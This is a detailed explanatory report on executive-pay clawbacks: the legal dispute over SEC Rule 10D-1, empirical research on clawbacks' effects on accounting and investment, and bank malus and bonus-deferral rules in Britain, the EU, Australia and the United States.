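Section 954 applies when a company must restate its accounts because of "material noncompliance" with reporting requirements. Trotter, a partner at the law firm Latham & Watkins, argues that a "little r" restatement can't meet this test. The company's accounts for earlier years were not materially wrong. This year's would have been, but the company corrected the problem before publishing them, so Trotter calls this noncompliance "that never materializes". Trotter argues from the SEC's own figures that including these restatements made the rule more than four times as broad as Congress had allowed. Trotter also objects that the rule covers some people who are not executive officers.

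The SEC had considered the first objection before it adopted the rule, and answered that Section 954 does not limit material noncompliance to accounts a company has already published. A company has to correct the old figures because the accumulated error would make the current ones materially wrong, and the SEC thought that was enough to count as material noncompliance.

Trotter's reading fits the law's wording better, since a company seems to have complied with its reporting requirements if every report it published was materially accurate. The SEC's reading better serves the law's purpose because it prevents executives from escaping repayment by having an error classed as minor. Courts may now give the wording more weight, because in *Loper Bright* (2024) the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a law means, instead of accepting any reasonable interpretation by the agency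 in charge of it.

A successful challenge on this point would not bring back the misconduct test, because Congress itself removed it, and the Senate report states that recovery does not depend on a finding of misconduct. The chief executive who received $1 million on overstated income would still owe $400,000 if the error was material to the published accounts, but she would no longer have to return the $240,000 in the little r example. Such sums will often be small, because a restatement counts as little r only if each year's error is immaterial.

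### The proposal of November 2026

On 13 November 2026 the SEC proposed a broad rewrite of its rules on what companies must publish about executive pay. *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) does not list Rule 10D-1, the source of the separate duty to recover excess pay, among the rules and forms to be amended. If the SEC adopts the proposal, companies will still need a recovery policy, and executives will still owe the same amount after a restatement.

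At present, a company must file its clawback policy with its annual report. It must also tick boxes on the report's cover to show whether the accounts correct an earlier error and whether the correction required it to check for excess pay. If a check was required, the company must report what it did about recovering any excess and the total it is owed. For each "named executive officer", it must also report any amount that has been unpaid for 180 days or more and any amount it has decided not to pursue.

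The proposal would move the reporting of recovery actions to a new item, 402(g), and shrink the group of named officers. According to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026), most companies would report on two people, the chief executive and the finance chief, instead of the five they generally report on now. If individual clawback figures are still required only for named officers, a company would no longer have to publish the head of manufacturing's unpaid $100,000 under her name, even if she is among its five best-paid officers. She would still owe the money, but shareholders would find it harder to tell whether the company was collecting from everyone or only from the two people at the top.

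The SEC had proposed lighter pay disclosure for smaller companies earlier in 2026. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Morrison & Foerster Discuss SEC Proposal Scaling Back Executive Compensation Disclosure* (2026) estimates that about 81% of public companies would qualify. When the SEC refused to exempt small companies from the recovery rule, it cited research finding that they are more likely to make accounting errors.

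Neither proposal has changed what companies must publish. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) advises them to prepare their 2027 reports to shareholders under the current rules. If the SEC adopts the November proposal during 2027, companies whose financial year is the calendar year could use the new rules in 2028 and would have to use them in 2029.

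## What clawbacks do to accounting, investment and pay

Hundreds of American companies adopted clawbacks voluntarily long before Rule 10D-1, and most research on the effects of clawbacks compares these companies with ones that had none. Their policies were usually weaker than the current rule, because most let the board recover pay only after misconduct. In *The effects of firm-initiated clawback provisions on earnings quality and auditor behavior*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2012) followed 2,183 nonfinancial companies in the Russell 3000, an index that covers most of the US stock market. Of these companies, 18 had a clawback in 2005 and 343 had one by 2009.

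### Misstated accounts before and after adoption

The study checked whether each company later had to restate its profit for any year from 2000 to 2009. Companies that adopted a clawback later restated their profit for 11.9% of the years before they had one and 1.3% of the years after (about 11 of 818).

Because misstatements also became rarer at companies without clawbacks, the researchers matched 254 adopters with 254 non-adopters that had seemed about equally likely to adopt, judging by their size, debt, profits, past restatements and boards. They gave each of the non-adopters an imaginary adoption date. After that date, a non-adopter's chance of misstating a year's profit fell by about six percentage points. The chance at adopters fell by about 12 points, so roughly half of their improvement probably had some other cause.

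Investors also seemed to trust the adopters' profits more. Share prices usually move when profits beat or miss analysts' forecasts, and they should move further if investors believe the figures. After adoption, a surprise worth 1% of the share price moved adopters' shares by an extra 0.8%, compared with the change at other companies. Auditors reported serious weaknesses in adopters' financial controls less often, charged adopters 6.5% less and finished their reports a day or two sooner.

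deHaan, Hodge and Shevlin (2013), in *Does Voluntary Adoption of a Clawback Provision Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, also compared adopters with matched companies. They too found fewer misstatements and a stronger response from investors.

### Which companies chose a clawback

Boards that choose clawbacks may differ from other boards in ways that also affect the accounts. For example, they might want to advertise accounts that are already reliable. If so, their companies should have misstated profits less often than others before adopting clawbacks. Chan and colleagues found that they had misstated profits slightly more often, although the difference was only marginally significant.

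That result fits another explanation equally well. A board that discovers problems in its accounts might replace the finance chief, buy better software and adopt a clawback in the same year. Chan and colleagues looked for signs of wider reform in seven features of each company, including director independence and audit committee size. These changed no more at adopters than at other companies. But committee size is a poor guide to how hard a committee works, and none of the seven features would reveal a new finance chief.

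Research suggests that companies adopting clawbacks typically had fairly independent boards, and often a recent reason to be unhappy with their executives. Huang, Lim and Ng (2018) found in *Not Clawing the Hand that Feeds You* that boards were less likely to adopt a clawback if more of their directors had joined under the current chief executive. *Clawback provision adoption, corporate governance, and investment decisions* found that adoption was also less likely where the chief executive chaired the board or had served for a long time. *M&A decisions and US firms' voluntary adoption of Clawback provisions* reports that companies were more likely to adopt clawbacks after making acquisitions that investors disliked.

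Remesal (2018), in *Clawback Provisions, Executive Pay*, tried to get around this problem by using directors who sit on more than one board. When one company adopts a clawback, its directors may take the idea to another, regardless of the state of that company's accounts. Studying clawbacks this way, Remesal found that they reduced earnings manipulation at companies that had previously had few independent directors. This evidence is useful because such boards seem among the least likely to have planned a reform anyway. Still, a director who brings a clawback from another company may also be stricter about the accounts, which could itself reduce manipulation.

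### Fewer errors, or fewer admissions

A restatement happens only if someone finds an error and the company admits it. A clawback gives executives a reason to resist admitting it, because they may have to repay part of their bonuses. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management after Voluntary Adoption*, credit this objection to the economist Diane Denis, who added that auditors might also search less carefully at companies with clawbacks. The lower audit fees in the 2012 study may therefore mean either that the accounts needed less checking or that auditors searched less carefully.

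Errors also take time to emerge. The average misstatement in the 2012 study was discovered after about 15 months, and most of the companies had adopted their clawbacks only two or three years before the data ended. The researchers repeated their test without 2009, the last year of data, and reached the same conclusion. Even so, the rate of 1.3% looks unusually low compared with later figures. Strategic Finance's *Clawback provisions for executive compensation* describes a 2017 working paper in which Babenko and co-authors examined 242 companies that had restated their earnings after adopting a clawback.

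Erkens and colleagues addressed the objection with six measures that do not depend on restatements. Two were based on weaknesses in financial controls, one reported by managers and the other by auditors, and two were based on audit fees. The fifth was how often profit came within a cent of analysts' forecasts, which can be a sign of manipulation, and the sixth was how share prices responded to profit surprises. All six improved more at companies with strong clawbacks than at similar companies with weak ones.

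Some of these measures are open to the same doubt as restatements. An executive who would hide an error might also avoid reporting weak controls, and lower audit fees remain ambiguous. The drop in how often firms met forecasts by suspiciously narrow margins is more persuasive, because it doesn't depend on anyone admitting a problem. It makes it less likely that clawbacks merely suppressed restatements, though they may have suppressed some.

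### Strong and weak clawbacks

To measure strength, Erkens and colleagues analysed the wording of clawback policies from 2007 to 2013 and gave each a score from zero to one on five features:

- how many kinds of pay the board can recover
- how many employees the policy covers
- whether the board must recover the pay or merely may
- how far back the policy reaches
- which events trigger it, and whether the board must prove misconduct

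The average total was 1.85 out of five, and the highest was 3.37. A clawback counted as strong if it scored above that year's median. The researchers then compared 249 companies that adopted strong clawbacks with 249 similar ones that adopted weak clawbacks.

| | Before adoption | After adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Years with misstated profit, strong clawbacks | 10.7% | 4.5% |
| Years with misstated profit, weak clawbacks | 12.2% | 14.5% |
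| Chief executives leaving each year, strong clawbacks | 12.0% | 8.1% |
| Chief executives leaving each year, weak clawbacks | 10.5% | 10.1% |

Misstatements fell by more than half at companies with strong clawbacks. Weak clawbacks made no detectable difference compared with having none, and Erkens and colleagues concluded that companies adopted them for show. Fewer chief executives left after their company adopted a strong clawback, perhaps because boards often dismiss chief executives after a restatement and there were fewer restatements.

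The typical strong clawback scored about 2.1 on a five-point scale and the typical weak one about 1.5. This gap is modest, so better drafting alone would be unlikely to have such a large effect. It seems more likely that a board that takes its accounts seriously writes a stricter policy and also makes other improvements. Erkens and colleagues favour this explanation, which they call broader reform.

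They also calculated how strong a hidden difference between the companies would have to be to undermine their results. Suppose two companies look the same in the data, but one has a more determined board. If that made its odds of choosing a strong clawback about 1.6 times as high, the difference in misstated years might no longer be statistically significant, and a board's determination could easily have an effect that large.

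### Whether executives receive more pay in return

Executives may ask for higher pay in return for accepting the risk of a clawback. deHaan and colleagues found that chief executives' pay rose after companies adopted clawbacks.

Erkens and colleagues found a different pattern when they separated strong clawbacks from weak ones. Chief executives' pay rose by roughly 30% after companies adopted strong clawbacks and by more than 50% after they adopted weak ones. After adjusting for other differences, they estimated that total pay at strong adopters was about 17.5% lower than if it had grown as it did at weak adopters. Compared with companies that had no clawback, the shortfall was about 10% and only marginally significant. Weak adopters seemed to pay somewhat more than companies without a clawback, but that difference could be due to chance.

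The researchers treat the slower growth in pay as evidence of broader reform. A chief executive whose board adds a strong clawback and changes nothing else bears more risk from other people's errors and should receive more pay. If the board also hires better accountants and improves its controls, that risk shrinks, and she has less reason to ask for a raise.

The argument is sensible, but the risk from other people's errors is probably too small to explain such large differences. Suppose a chief executive earns an annual bonus of $3 million, there is a 5% chance that someone else's mistake has inflated it, and the board would then recover a fifth of it. Her expected loss is $30,000 a year, while Erkens and colleagues estimate a difference in total pay of $1.2 million. Tougher boards may have been less generous. Or executives who stopped inflating profit may have earned smaller bonuses under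 the same formulas, which could happen even if the clawback was the only reform.

A clawback can also lead a company to tie bonuses more closely to profit. *Voluntary Clawback Adoption and the Use of Financial Measures* (Kroos, Schabus and Verbeeten, 2018) found this effect in the bonuses of chief financial officers. Boards have a reason to tie these bonuses only loosely to profit, because chief financial officers are responsible for the accounts and may be tempted to adjust the figures if they stand to earn a large profit bonus. The American Accounting Association reports that the link to profit became 98% stronger on average after companies adopted clawbacks, with a smaller increase where the accounts were easier to manipulate.

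Remesal found that at companies with few independent directors, adopting a clawback made the value of executives' unvested pay more sensitive to the company's performance. This could lengthen executives' time horizons more directly. If boards commonly respond this way, some of the benefit of a clawback may come from the long-term pay they add alongside it.

### Cutting spending instead of inflating profit

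Tying bonuses more closely to profit increases the reward for raising profit by any method, honest or not. A clawback penalises reporting false profits but not cutting spending, so it may push executives to cut spending instead.

Suppose a chief executive's bonus would rise by $400,000 if she reported another $20 million of profit. She could do that by recording false sales or by cancelling $20 million of research that would eventually have been worth $30 million. She owns 1% of the company, so cancelling the research would lose it $10 million and her $100,000. She might lose her job for recording false sales, a risk that costs her $90,000 on average. A clawback adds a 30% chance of having to repay the $400,000.

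| | Record false sales | Cancel the research |
|---|---|---|
| Extra bonus | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Average cost of possible dismissal | −$90,000 | none |
| Loss on her own shares | none | −$100,000 |
| Her gain without a clawback | $310,000 | $300,000 |
| Average repayment under the clawback | −$120,000 | none |
| Her gain with a clawback | $190,000 | $300,000 |

Suppose a clawback leads an executive to raise profit by cancelling research instead of falsifying the accounts. The published profit is then accurate, but the company has lost a worthwhile project. False accounts can also do serious harm, especially to people who buy shares at inflated prices, but a company can correct its accounts much more easily than it can recover several lost years of research. A clawback may therefore improve the accounts while making executives run the business more short-sightedly.

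Chan and colleagues (2015) tested for this switch at 236 adopters and 236 matched companies. They looked for profit that seemed high relative to cash received, and for unusually low spending on research, advertising and overheads. In years when accounting adjustments raised profit, those adjustments were smaller after adoption by about 2% of assets. The three kinds of spending fell by about 2.4% of assets, relative to the change at matched companies. They also found unusually low cash flow, which can mean that a company has boosted sales with discounts or easy credit.

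By their count, 58% of adopters switched from adjusting their accounts to changing the business itself, compared with 30% of the matched companies. The switch was concentrated among fast-growing companies and those whose institutional investors traded often. Executives at these companies probably face the most pressure to meet forecasts, because the share price can fall sharply when they miss one.

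The estimated cuts are surprisingly large, at about $20 million a year for a company with $856 million of assets, the median in the first vesting study by Edmans and colleagues. In that study, the estimated effect of a large increase in vesting equity was less than $2 million a year. The two figures cover different kinds of spending, and some of the overheads that adopters cut may have been waste.

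If the cuts had removed only waste, profits should have stayed higher afterwards. Among adopters that made more of these changes to the business, profit rose by 1.9% of assets in the year of adoption, compared with other companies, then fell by about as much over the next two or three years. Their shares also did well at first and poorly over the following three years. This looks like myopia, but the researchers picked these companies partly because their spending was unusually low in the adoption year. Low spending raises profit for a year, and both may return to normal later with or without a clawback.

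The evidence that executives gave up accounting tricks is also less clear than the evidence that they cut spending. Average accounting adjustments hardly changed after firms adopted clawbacks. They shrank only in years when they raised profit. But the raw figures suggest that adjustments that lowered profit shrank too, so the accounts may simply have become steadier.

Biddle also argues in *Incentives and Corporate Decisions* that managers respond to clawbacks by changing how they manage performance. In that research, companies whose executives had a lot of pay tied to performance and shares moved money from research into capital spending, such as buildings and equipment, and their investment became less efficient. This shift raises profit in the short term because a company usually deducts research spending at once but spreads the cost of equipment over the years it is in use. Moving $50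 million from research to machines that last ten years raises this year's profit by about $45 million, although total investment stays the same.

Clawbacks can also have good effects on investment. The study of acquisitions found that investors viewed companies' acquisitions more positively after the companies adopted clawbacks. An executive who can no longer safely hide a disappointing acquisition in the accounts has more reason to choose a good one.

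### After the rule became compulsory

Michael Dambra, Andrea Pawliczek and Bryce Schonberger used data from 2019 to 2024 to compare companies that had to adopt a clawback for the first time under Rule 10D-1 with companies that already had one. Leeds School of Business' *After new SEC rule, companies are strengthening accounting—not executive pay* describes their results. The newly covered companies hired more accountants, paid higher audit fees and published their results sooner. Their share prices rose by about 1% to 2% around the SEC's main announcements about the rule.

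They did not raise chief executives' pay or make it less dependent on performance. This surprised Schonberger, whose earlier research found that boards often rearranged pay in response to another disclosure rule. *Research suggests SEC rule to curb CEO pay improves financial reporting* (Richter, 2025) reports that some companies even tied more of the chief executive's pay to performance measures that the clawback covers.

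Pay did not rise relative to companies that already had clawbacks, which is reassuring, but the rule affected those companies too. Most of their earlier clawbacks applied only in cases of misconduct, so their executives also faced a stricter policy. If both groups had raised pay by the same amount to make up for the rule, the comparison would not have detected it.

Audit fees are hard to interpret here too. Chan and colleagues treated lower fees at voluntary adopters as a sign of better accounts, while Dambra and colleagues treat higher fees under the rule the same way. Both could be right if voluntary adopters had already fixed their problems and the newly covered companies were paying for extra checks. But fees that can rise or fall when accounts improve are weak evidence of improvement. The extra accountants are better evidence that companies were making an effort. It will take longer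 to establish whether that effort has prevented misstatements, because companies did not need policies in place until December 2023 and errors often take more than a year to surface.

A compulsory clawback will probably work differently from a voluntary one. Investors learn nothing about a board from a policy every company must have. The rule also applies to boards that had avoided clawbacks, including those close to their chief executives, and these boards may be slow to look for errors that would trigger one. Erkens and colleagues warned against assuming that a mandate would bring the same benefits, although the SEC cited their study in support of its rule.

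However, Rule 10D-1 is stricter than most voluntary policies. If a clawback's wording matters more than broader reform, companies that had a weak policy or none should gain the most. Otherwise, the gains will depend on whether the rule prompts companies to reform, which some seem to have begun doing, since they have hired new accounting staff.

The rule may also lead more companies to cut useful spending, because it applies to the fast-growing companies where Chan and colleagues found the largest shift toward such cuts. More accountants won't prevent this, since a company can cut research and report the cut accurately. A full test of the rule would therefore have to track research spending at newly covered companies as well as their restatements.

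## Malus and compulsory bonus deferral at banks

A clawback triggered only by false accounts does little about bad loans, because a loan can earn correctly reported profit for years before the borrower defaults. Suppose a bank's lending team makes £500 million of property loans that earn 2% a year more than the bank pays for the money. The bank reports £10 million of profit a year and gives the team a tenth of it as a bonus. In the fourth year property prices fall and the bank loses £60 million. Over the four years the bank loses £30 million before bonuses, but the team collects £3 million. Much of the 2% was payment for the risk of default, and in the good years nobody could easily tell it from profit.

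A trader can do this even faster by selling ten years of insurance against a company's default and reporting most of the expected profit in the first year.

A bank's shareholders may not object to risky loans, because they keep the gains when the loans pay off, while deposit insurers or taxpayers may bear part of a very large loss. This is the main argument for requiring banks to defer bonuses instead of leaving the choice to their boards.

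### The principles and standards of 2009

After the financial crisis, G20 leaders endorsed a set of pay principles in April 2009 and more detailed standards that September. Both came from the international body of central banks, finance ministries and regulators now called the Financial Stability Board. Under the principles, banks should adjust pay for every kind of risk, and bonuses should shrink when risks turn out badly as well as grow when they turn out well. Banks should also time payments to match how long the risks last, so that a bonus for taking a ten-year risk does not become final after one year.

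The Financial Stability Board's *FSB Principles for Sound Compensation Practices Implementation Standards* (2009) added numbers for senior executives and other employees whose decisions affect a bank's risk:

- The bank should defer a substantial part of their variable pay, such as 40% to 60%, and more than 60% for the most senior and highest paid.
- Deferral should last at least three years, and awards should vest no faster than in equal yearly instalments.
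- More than half of variable pay should be in shares or similar instruments, with a retention period.
- If the bank or the business line does badly while an award is vesting, the bank should cancel unvested parts of it.

The standards' term for this last measure is clawback, but British regulators would call it malus. Under the standards, banks should also stop employees from using personal hedging to escape the risk.

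If the bank in the example had deferred 60% of each bonus for three years, it would still have held £1.2 million of the team's £3 million when the loans failed. It would already have paid out the other £1.8 million, partly because some deferred instalments of the first two bonuses would have vested.

### How a bank decides on malus

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to consider applying malus after misbehaviour or a serious error by an employee, a material downturn in performance, or a material failure of risk management. A risk management failure counts even if the bank has lost no money, so a trader who exceeds her limits and makes a profit can still lose part of her deferred bonus.

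The bank must also look beyond the person who did wrong. It should consider colleagues who knew about the problem, or should have known, and failed to act; senior people responsible for the area or for the bank's culture; and staff in control functions, such as compliance, whose checks failed. If the failure was widespread, the bank can cut the bonus pool for a whole business unit.

Suppose a sales team misleads customers and the bank has to pay £40 million in fines and compensation. The bank might cancel all unvested awards for the team leader, half for a manager who ignored complaints, and a quarter for the compliance chief whose staff missed the pattern. These fractions are invented, because the rules contain no formula. The bank has to weigh fines, losses, harm to customers and damage to its reputation, and may also consider how close each person was to the problem.

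The board's pay committee usually decides whether to apply malus. The audit, compliance, legal and risk departments supply evidence, and the employee can give her side. The bank explains any cut in writing. The committee should set out in advance the kinds of cases that may lead to malus but can add others later. If the costs keep growing after the first decision, it should consider a further cut.

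Since October 2025 a British rule has also required banks to consider cutting bonuses further up the management chain after a bad outcome. Some banks asked how far up to go, and what to do when the loss came partly from market turmoil. The regulators declined to say, because they thought detailed guidance would make it harder for banks to respond to different situations. This is reasonable, but it gives a committee wide discretion to spare a senior colleague if it wants to.

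### Why malus is easier to use than clawback

Malus is easier to enforce because the bank still has the money, so an employee who objects has to bring the claim.

British clawback also applies in fewer situations than malus. Doyle Clayton's *Bonus Clawbacks* (2014) notes that the regulator dropped a proposal to allow clawback for poor results at the bank or business unit, which left misconduct and failures of risk management as the grounds. If the lending team followed the bank's policies and property prices fell, the bank could use malus because of the downturn, but it would have to find a failure of risk management to claw back bonuses it had already paid.

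### Rules in the EU, Australia and the United States

The European Union made deferral a legal requirement and tightened the rules in a 2019 directive (CRD V). Under EU law, all of an employee's variable pay can be subject to malus or clawback. Australia's bank regulator, APRA, introduced a stricter timetable for large banks in 2023. The table gives the minimum terms for material risk-takers, meaning employees whose work can significantly affect a bank's risk. Small banks and modest bonuses are often exempt.

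| | Part of the bonus deferred | Length of deferral | Earliest vesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, senior managers of significant banks | 40%, or 60% of very large bonuses | 5 years | After 1 year |
| EU, other material risk-takers | 40%, or 60% of very large bonuses | 4 years | After 1 year |
| UK, all material risk-takers | 40% of the first £660,000 and 60% of the rest | 4 years | After 1 year |
| Australia, chief executives | 60% | 6 years | After 4 years |
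| Australia, other senior managers | 40% | 5 years | After 4 years |
| United States | No general rule | None | None |

The date of the first instalment matters as much as the length of deferral. The chief executive of a large Australian bank receives none of her deferred bonus for four years, while her British counterpart can receive all of hers in instalments over the same period.

In the United States, Section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act ordered six agencies to write a joint rule by April 2011 against bonuses that encourage inappropriate risks at financial institutions with at least $1 billion in assets. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, describes how the agencies failed to produce the rule. A 2011 draft would have made larger institutions defer half of executive officers' incentive pay for three years. A 2016 draft raised this to 60% for four years at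 the largest institutions. A 2019 draft returned to general principles, but the agencies never published it.

Four of the six agencies reissued the 2016 text in 2024. The Federal Reserve did not join because it wanted to study current pay practices first, and the SEC did not join either. According to GAO, the main obstacle is that some agency leaders want specific requirements while others prefer broad principles. The agencies also regulate very different businesses, from credit unions to stockbrokers.

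GAO urged all six agencies in February 2025 to finish the rule, and all six agreed. The next month the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the four agencies behind the 2024 proposal, withdrew it, ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported. The SEC moved the rule to its long-term agenda, according to Dunshee (2025) in *Reg Flex Agenda*. It told GAO in December 2025 that it could not act alone. In February and March 2026 the other agencies told GAO either that they had nothing new to report or that they were still willing to work on a joint rule, which remained unfinished almost 15 years after the deadline.

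American banks defer pay, partly because regulators issued general guidance in 2010. By 2011 the large banks that supervisors reviewed were deferring, on average, more than 60% of senior executives' incentive pay. But GAO found that the three large banks that failed in early 2023 had pay packages that were much like those of similar banks and included the safeguards that the guidance recommends. The failed banks' top executives disposed of about $214 million of shares in the 27 months to March 2023, and one of the banks paid bonuses on the day it failed.

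### Britain's seven-year rule and its reversal

For pay from 2016 onwards, Britain made highly paid senior managers wait seven years for the last of a deferred bonus, and none of it could vest before the third year. According to Brunt-Seymour in *Top bankers face bonus clawback for up to 10 years*, the accounting firm PwC said the rules gave British banking the tightest bonus regulation in the world. Andrew Bailey, then head of the Prudential Regulation Authority, said the aim was to encourage people to take more responsibility for their actions.

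In November 2024 that regulator and the Financial Conduct Authority, which oversees how financial firms treat customers, proposed cutting the wait to five years for senior managers and four for other material risk-takers. After hearing from 20 respondents, they went further. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025) set a four-year minimum for everyone from October 2025. (The regulators' press release describes this as a cut from eight years, because it includes a retention period of up to a year that they abolished at the same time.)

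They also reduced the amount that banks must defer. Previously, a bank had to defer 60% of the whole bonus if it exceeded £500,000, and usually 40% if it didn't. A banker whose bonus rose from £499,000 to £501,000 therefore received £99,000 less upfront. Now the 60% rate applies only to the part above £660,000. For a senior manager with a £1 million bonus, the bank must defer £264,000 (40% of the first £660,000) plus £204,000 (60% of the remaining £340,000). The total is £468,000, compared with £600,000 before.

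If the bank pays the deferred part in equal instalments as early as the rules allow, the amount it can still cancel falls much faster than it used to.

| Time since the award | Unvested under the old rules | Unvested under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| At the award | £600,000 | £468,000 |
| 1 year | £600,000 | £351,000 |
| 2 years | £600,000 | £234,000 |
| 3 years | £480,000 | £117,000 |
| 4 years | £360,000 | Nothing |
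| 5 years | £240,000 | Nothing |
| 6 years | £120,000 | Nothing |
| 7 years | Nothing | Nothing |

The pay duration of the whole bonus, including the part paid immediately, falls from 3 years to about 1.2, a proportionally larger cut than the one from seven years to four.

The manager can also receive more cash immediately. At least half of a bonus must still be in shares or similar instruments, but banks no longer have to split each part, upfront and deferred, equally between cash and shares. If the bank pays the whole deferred part in shares, it can pay her £500,000 in cash at once, instead of £200,000. The regulators argue that this change strengthens incentives because deferred shares lose value when the bank does badly.

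Many lower-paid risk-takers no longer face compulsory deferral. Banks could previously exempt people with bonuses of up to £44,000. They can now exempt anyone who earns no more than £660,000 in total and whose bonus is at most 33% of their total pay. Someone earning £660,000 could therefore receive a bonus of almost £218,000 immediately.

Banks may also apply the shorter schedule to bonuses they awarded in earlier years. This is hard to justify as an incentive, because the executives have already made the decisions those bonuses rewarded. It also gives them less reason to stay, as happened in 2005 when American companies let options vest early.

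### What happened to malus and clawback

Malus applies only to unvested pay, so the longest period over which it can apply to the senior managers covered by the old rule fell from seven years to four. The minimum clawback period for material risk-takers above the exemption threshold stayed at seven years from the award, and for senior managers it can still extend to ten during an investigation. For material risk-takers below the threshold, it is five years, or one if the bank doesn't defer the bonus.

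A British bank whose loans fail in year five must therefore rely on clawback or on cutting newer bonuses. The regulators point to newer bonuses as a safeguard, since a bank may reduce any unvested award, whichever year it was for. A manager who receives £1 million every year would have about £1.2 million unvested just after each award, down from £3 million under the old rules. The safeguard is weaker for people who have left. If the same manager left, she would have £117,000 unvested three years after her last award, compared with £1.2 million under the old rules.

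### The arguments over the shorter wait

The regulators wanted British banks to compete more easily for staff, and most other countries with such rules require shorter deferral than Britain did. They also argued that a simpler rule would be easier to apply. In the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025), its head, Sam Woods, said the reform would cut red tape without bringing back the reckless pay of 2008.

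Another hope is that shorter deferral will lead bankers to accept more of their pay as bonuses, which a bank can cut in a bad year much more easily than salaries. But a bank would have to move £220,000 from salary into a £1 million bonus to bring the deferred part back up to £600,000, and that part would still vest sooner.

HSBC is making this kind of shift. Butcher (2026), in *HSBC's bigger bonuses*, reports that the bank plans to pay more in bonuses and less in salaries and allowances. Between 2023 and 2025, fixed pay for material risk-takers in its investment bank had already fallen 7.5%, while their bonuses rose 6%. The shift began before the new deferral rules, so Britain's removal of its bonus cap in 2023 is a more likely cause.

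The argument against shorter deferral is that harm may emerge after the bonus has been paid out. The regulators accepted that this would become more likely, and one respondent warned that the change should not encourage a risk-taking culture. Another respondent wanted bonuses deferred for only three years because most bad outcomes, it argued, appear by then. The Prudential Regulation Authority's analysis found that fewer than half of bad outcomes were discovered within three years of the decision, but 70% were discovered within four.

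The regulators treat the 70% figure as support for a four-year minimum. The support would be stronger if the whole deferred sum vested only at the end of the fourth year. Under yearly instalments, only a quarter of the sum remains unvested after three years, when more than half of the bad outcomes are still undiscovered. The figure also doesn't weight outcomes by the size of the loss, so a rare failure that ruins a bank counts the same as a small one. If the analysis covers mainly recent decisions, it may also miss harm that takes a decade to appear.

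Banks can still choose longer deferral, and the regulators suggest some may want to. But a bank that kept the seven-year schedule would have to compete for staff with rivals that pay everything within four years, and several respondents had supported the change because they wanted to help recruitment.

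## Whether bank deferral rules reduce risk-taking

Regulators who make banks defer bonuses assume that bankers control how much risk a bank takes, that losses from bad risks often appear years later, and that bankers will avoid those risks if they stand to lose money when the losses appear. If all three assumptions hold, longer deferral should make banks safer.

Each assumption has some support. A chief executive can endanger a whole bank, but the British rules also covered 1,746 people at Barclays alone in 2020, few of whom could have done so by themselves. British regulators' figures suggest that bad risks often surface late. It is less certain that having money at stake deters bankers. In *Deregulating Banker Pay*, De Angelis, Doshi and colleagues (2026) cite a study of American financial firms before the 2008 crisis, in which Kolasinski and Yang found that firms whose chief executives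 could cash out sooner held more subprime mortgages and were more likely to get into distress. But they also cite Fahlenbrach and Stulz, who found no sign that banks did better in the crisis when their chief executives' incentives were better aligned with shareholders' interests.

The argument also depends on the rest of the banker's contract staying the same, an assumption that regulators rarely state. A bank that has to defer bonuses for longer can change their size, the targets that trigger them or the banker's salary.

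### Redesigning pay around a rule

Suppose a chief executive earns 1% of any gain in her bank's value. A safe project would gain $100 million for certain. A risky one has an even chance of gaining $300 million or ruining the bank. Shareholders prefer the risky project because creditors and taxpayers would bear most of the loss. She prefers it too, because it would pay her $1.5 million on average, compared with $1 million for the safe one.

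Now a regulator requires her to give up $1.2 million of earlier bonuses if the bank fails. The risky project is then worth only $900,000 to her on average, and she chooses the safe one. But shareholders can replace her bonus with 2% of any gain above $150 million. The safe project then pays her nothing, and the risky one still pays $900,000 on average after the possible clawback.

Tanaka and Thanassoulis (2017) show that shareholders can always make the bonus rise steeply enough with the bank's value to outweigh the clawback, without raising the executive's expected pay. Shareholders can get round a cap on bonuses in a similar way, by paying the maximum only if the bank hits a high target.

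This assumes that shareholders can rewrite the contract freely and want the risk. Kolm, Laux and Lóránth (2017), in *Bank Regulation, CEO Compensation, and Boards*, add that pay rules can be very effective when a board delegates decisions to the chief executive, but less so when the board makes the risky decisions itself.

### Why shareholders may want too much risk

*The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) models how shareholders respond to a deferral rule. In the model, lenders expect the government to rescue a failing bank, so they charge it the same low interest rate however risky it is. Borrowing therefore carries a subsidy that grows with the bank's chance of failure.

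If the bank fails at a constant rate of λ a year, r is the interest rate and k is the part of its investment that shareholders fund themselves, the subsidy per dollar invested is

(1 − k) × λ/(r + λ)

Suppose a bank invests $100 billion, 10% of it from shareholders, and the interest rate is 5%. The subsidy is worth $15 billion at a failure rate of 1% a year and almost $26 billion at 2%. Shareholders still lose the bank's future profits if it fails, so they want its managers to take some care, but less than would be best for society.

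Under a deferral rule, shareholders can still get any level of care from executives by adjusting the pay contract. The rule only changes what each level costs them. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore treat it as a kind of tax that raises no money, and ask whether it adds more to the cost of low care or high care.

### Why a moderate rule can work and a long one backfires

Suppose a bank fails at a rate of 25% a year if its manager takes no care, 10% if she takes basic care and 5% if she is thorough. Basic care costs her the equivalent of $500,000 in effort, and thorough care $900,000. The bank has to compensate her for that effort and also match another job offer worth $2 million. She receives her bonus only if the bank survives until the payment date, and her annual discount rate is ten percentage points above the bank's.

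Before pay is deducted, basic care is worth $1.3 million more to shareholders than no care, and thorough care is worth $2.25 million more. Taxpayers would also gain from thorough care, but shareholders ignore that.

Without a deferral rule, the bank's cheapest contract for getting an executive to take basic care pays her after about a year and a half, compared with about three years for thorough care. Her outside offer fixes how much her package must be worth, so the bank strengthens her incentive by waiting for more evidence before paying her.

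| Minimum deferral | Cost of pay, basic care | Cost of pay, thorough care | Shareholders' net gain over no care, basic | Shareholders' net gain over no care, thorough | Shareholders choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.90m | $3.90m | $0.40m | $0.35m | Basic care |
| 3 years | $2.98m | $3.90m | $0.32m | $0.35m | Thorough care |
| 10 years | $3.61m | $4.69m | −$0.31m | −$0.44m | No care |

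A three-year rule adds about $80,000 to the cost of basic care but almost nothing to the cost of thorough care, which already required a three-year wait. As a result, shareholders now prefer thorough care.

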